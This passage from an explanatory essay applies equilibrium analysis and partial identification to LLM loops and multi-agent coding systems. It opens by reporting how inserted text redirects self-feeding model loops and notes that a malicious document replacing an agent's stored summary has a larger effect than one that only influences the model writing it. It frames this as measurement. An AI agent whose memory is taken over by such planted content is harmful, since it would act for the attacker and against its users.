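In some loops, each output replaces the one before. Nearly all of these loops switched groups after an insertion, but mostly for the trivial reason that the inserted text became the next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text for one step without storing it, so that only the model's own output carried over, the switching rate fell to between 12% and 32%. For an agent that keeps a summary instead of its full history, it therefore matters whether a malicious document replaces the summary or only influences the model that writes it.

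Conversations between two simulated speakers seemed easier to disturb. When the model played both a curious user and a helpful assistant, 62% of conversations ended in a different group after five neutral tokens, compared with 22% to 26% of the loops that continued a single text. But two undisturbed conversations may also diverge more often than two undisturbed texts, so the noise floor for conversations would have to be measured before concluding that five tokens can redirect them.

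### When the equations allow several outcomes

As with the loop of retries and errors, data from a system at rest don't show how it settled. In the bathtub, for example, doubling the constant 1.1 wouldn't change any resting value.

A loop can also have several equilibria. Solving the equations finds them, and running the unrolled model step by step shows which ones the loop can reach. In the earlier example from Bongers and colleagues, x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² and x₂ = x₁, the equilibria are 0.5 and −0.5 when e is 0.5. Starting from 0, the values are 0.25, 0.44, 0.496 and so on towards 0.5. Starting from −0.49, the loop moves away from −0.5 and also approaches 0.5, while from −0.51 it falls without limit. It stays at −0.5 only if it arrives there exactly.

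Economists often have no such model. In 2003 the econometrician Elie Tamer analysed a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each might make a profit alone but lose money if both enter. For some levels of cost, the game has two equilibria, each with a different firm as the only entrant, and the model doesn't determine which occurs. It still predicts exactly how often both firms enter and how often neither does, and it sets limits on the other probabilities. This is **partial identification**, in which the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range.

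Two coding agents that share a list of bugs can be in the same position. Suppose that a bug's suitability for each agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent takes a bug if the number is above 0.2 and the other agent leaves the bug alone. If the other agent takes the bug, the number has to be above 0.8 to justify the duplicated work. (These numbers are invented.) The possible outcomes are:

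| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither agent takes the bug | 4% |
| Both take it | 4% |
| Only A can be the one to take it | 28% |
| Only B can be the one to take it | 28% |
| Either A or B takes it, but the model doesn't determine which | 36% |

The probability that A works on the bug alone is therefore between 28% and 64%. Suppose a developer changes A's prompt so that A takes an unclaimed bug at 0.1 instead of 0.2, which moves the range to 30% to 72%. If we know nothing about how the agents settle the undetermined cases, the new prompt could change this probability by −34 to +44 percentage points, so even the sign of the effect is unknown. If A gets the same fraction of the undetermined cases before and after the change, the effect is an increase of 2 to 8 points. Most of the uncertainty was about the selection rule, and more data on suitability wouldn't have reduced it.

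Developers of AI systems can often look this rule up. If the program always asks A first and B sees the answer, A gets every undetermined bug, and the new prompt raises A's share from 64% to 72%. A log of the request order contains the same information, but a table of who fixed which bug doesn't.

When agents interact repeatedly, their shared history may determine which end state they reach. In the game studied by Liu and colleagues, either cooperation or betrayal can sustain itself under the same model and rules, because the players see a record of earlier rounds. An investigator could test how much the opening matters by setting only the first few moves, varying them between runs, and letting the agents choose the rest. If later cooperation rates fell into two clusters according to those opening moves, the opening would be determining the outcome, even if it no longer appeared in the agents'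 prompts.
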